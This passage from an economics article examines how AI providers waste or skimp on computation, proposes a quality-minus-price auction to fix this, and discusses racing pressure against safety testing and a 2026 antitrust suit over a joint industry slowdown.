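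The researchers then simulated a market with nine small models from the Llama and Qwen families, which answered school mathematics problems. Each provider could have its model write between 1 and 64 answers and pick the best one. At the equilibrium, the best possible total benefit was 19% higher than the actual one. In a market with three reasoning models, where providers had fewer choices, the gap was only 0.6%. The size of the waste evidently depends a lot on the market.

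They propose an auction in which a user submits a set of sample questions, and each provider offers a level of quality and a price. A platform picks the offer with the highest value, meaning quality minus price. The user then pays an amount that leaves her with exactly the value of the second-best offer:

$$\text{payment} = \text{winner's quality} - \text{second-best value}.$$

The winner's own price doesn't affect this payment, so a provider has no reason to ask for more than its costs. It also gains nothing from wasteful computation, since an extra dollar of computation that adds 50 cents of quality raises the payment by 50 cents and the provider's costs by a dollar. Each provider therefore chooses the amount of computation that is best for society, and the best provider wins.

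However, users can lose even when the total benefit to society rises. In the diagnosis example, the first provider would win with little computation. The second provider's best offer, priced at cost, would leave the user with a net benefit of $0.50, so the first provider could charge $0.90 for an answer worth $1.40. Total benefit would rise from $0.80 to $1.15, but the user's part would fall from $0.55 to $0.50, while the provider's profit would rise from $0.25 to $0.65. Users do better when the second-best provider can offer nearly as much as the winner. In the simulation with nine models, the winner wrote 2 answers per question, compared with 16 in the ordinary market, and users' net benefit rose by 29%.

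The auction also requires someone to measure quality, which is feasible for mathematics or code but much harder for advice, where users most need protection. Providers could collude on their bids. The simulations used small models and assumed that every provider had the same profit margin, so their results are weak evidence of how much computation the leading companies waste. Extra computation often improves the answers, so the rising cost of running frontier models doesn't prove waste.

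Monthly subscriptions probably create the opposite problem. A provider that charges $20 a month earns nothing from additional computation, so it may use too little, at least until users notice and leave.

### The pressure to keep racing

The speed that benefits customers also puts a careful company at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading model loses about 7% of its share of revenue each week. A company that delays its next model by a month for more safety testing can expect its current one to lose roughly a quarter of its share. These figures come from customers who switch models unusually readily, and the market has grown so fast that the company's revenue may not fall. But the company would still lose ground to every rival that didn't wait, whereas none would fall behind if they all waited for the same month.

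Customers have some reason to reward safety. A bank, for example, will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, such as those that stop a model from helping someone else carry out a cyberattack. Competition gives companies little incentive to prevent that kind of harm unless the law makes them pay for the damage.

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked governments to support a global effort to slow down automated AI development. The signatories have an interest in the outcome, and their statement doesn't show how much safety work the companies have skipped.

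On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers across the United States. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and so reduced the value of the subscriptions.

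Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and suggested that the government could issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, without having to take part in them. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

The court has to decide whether a set of public statements amounts to an agreement. If it does, good intentions may not be much of a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended a rule that stopped them from competing on price for projects, arguing that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law doesn't allow a defense based on the claim that competition itself is harmful.

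The plaintiffs are right that a slowdown could cost customers money. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, the price of a given capability nearly halves in six months. If a six-month pause stopped that decline entirely, customers would afterward pay almost twice as much for the same capability as they otherwise would. The difference would probably be smaller, because companies could keep making existing models cheaper while they delayed more powerful ones. A slowdown would also lower the risk of accidents and misuse, and much of that benefit would go to people who don't subscribe to a chatbot.

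Companies that agree to slow down could also use safety as an excuse to compete less in general. An agreement to complete certain tests before each release would be easier to defend than one to release fewer models, since it would leave companies free to compete on everything else. The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if the companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption. But competition discourages companies from slowing down on their own, and President Trump has rejected calls for regulation.
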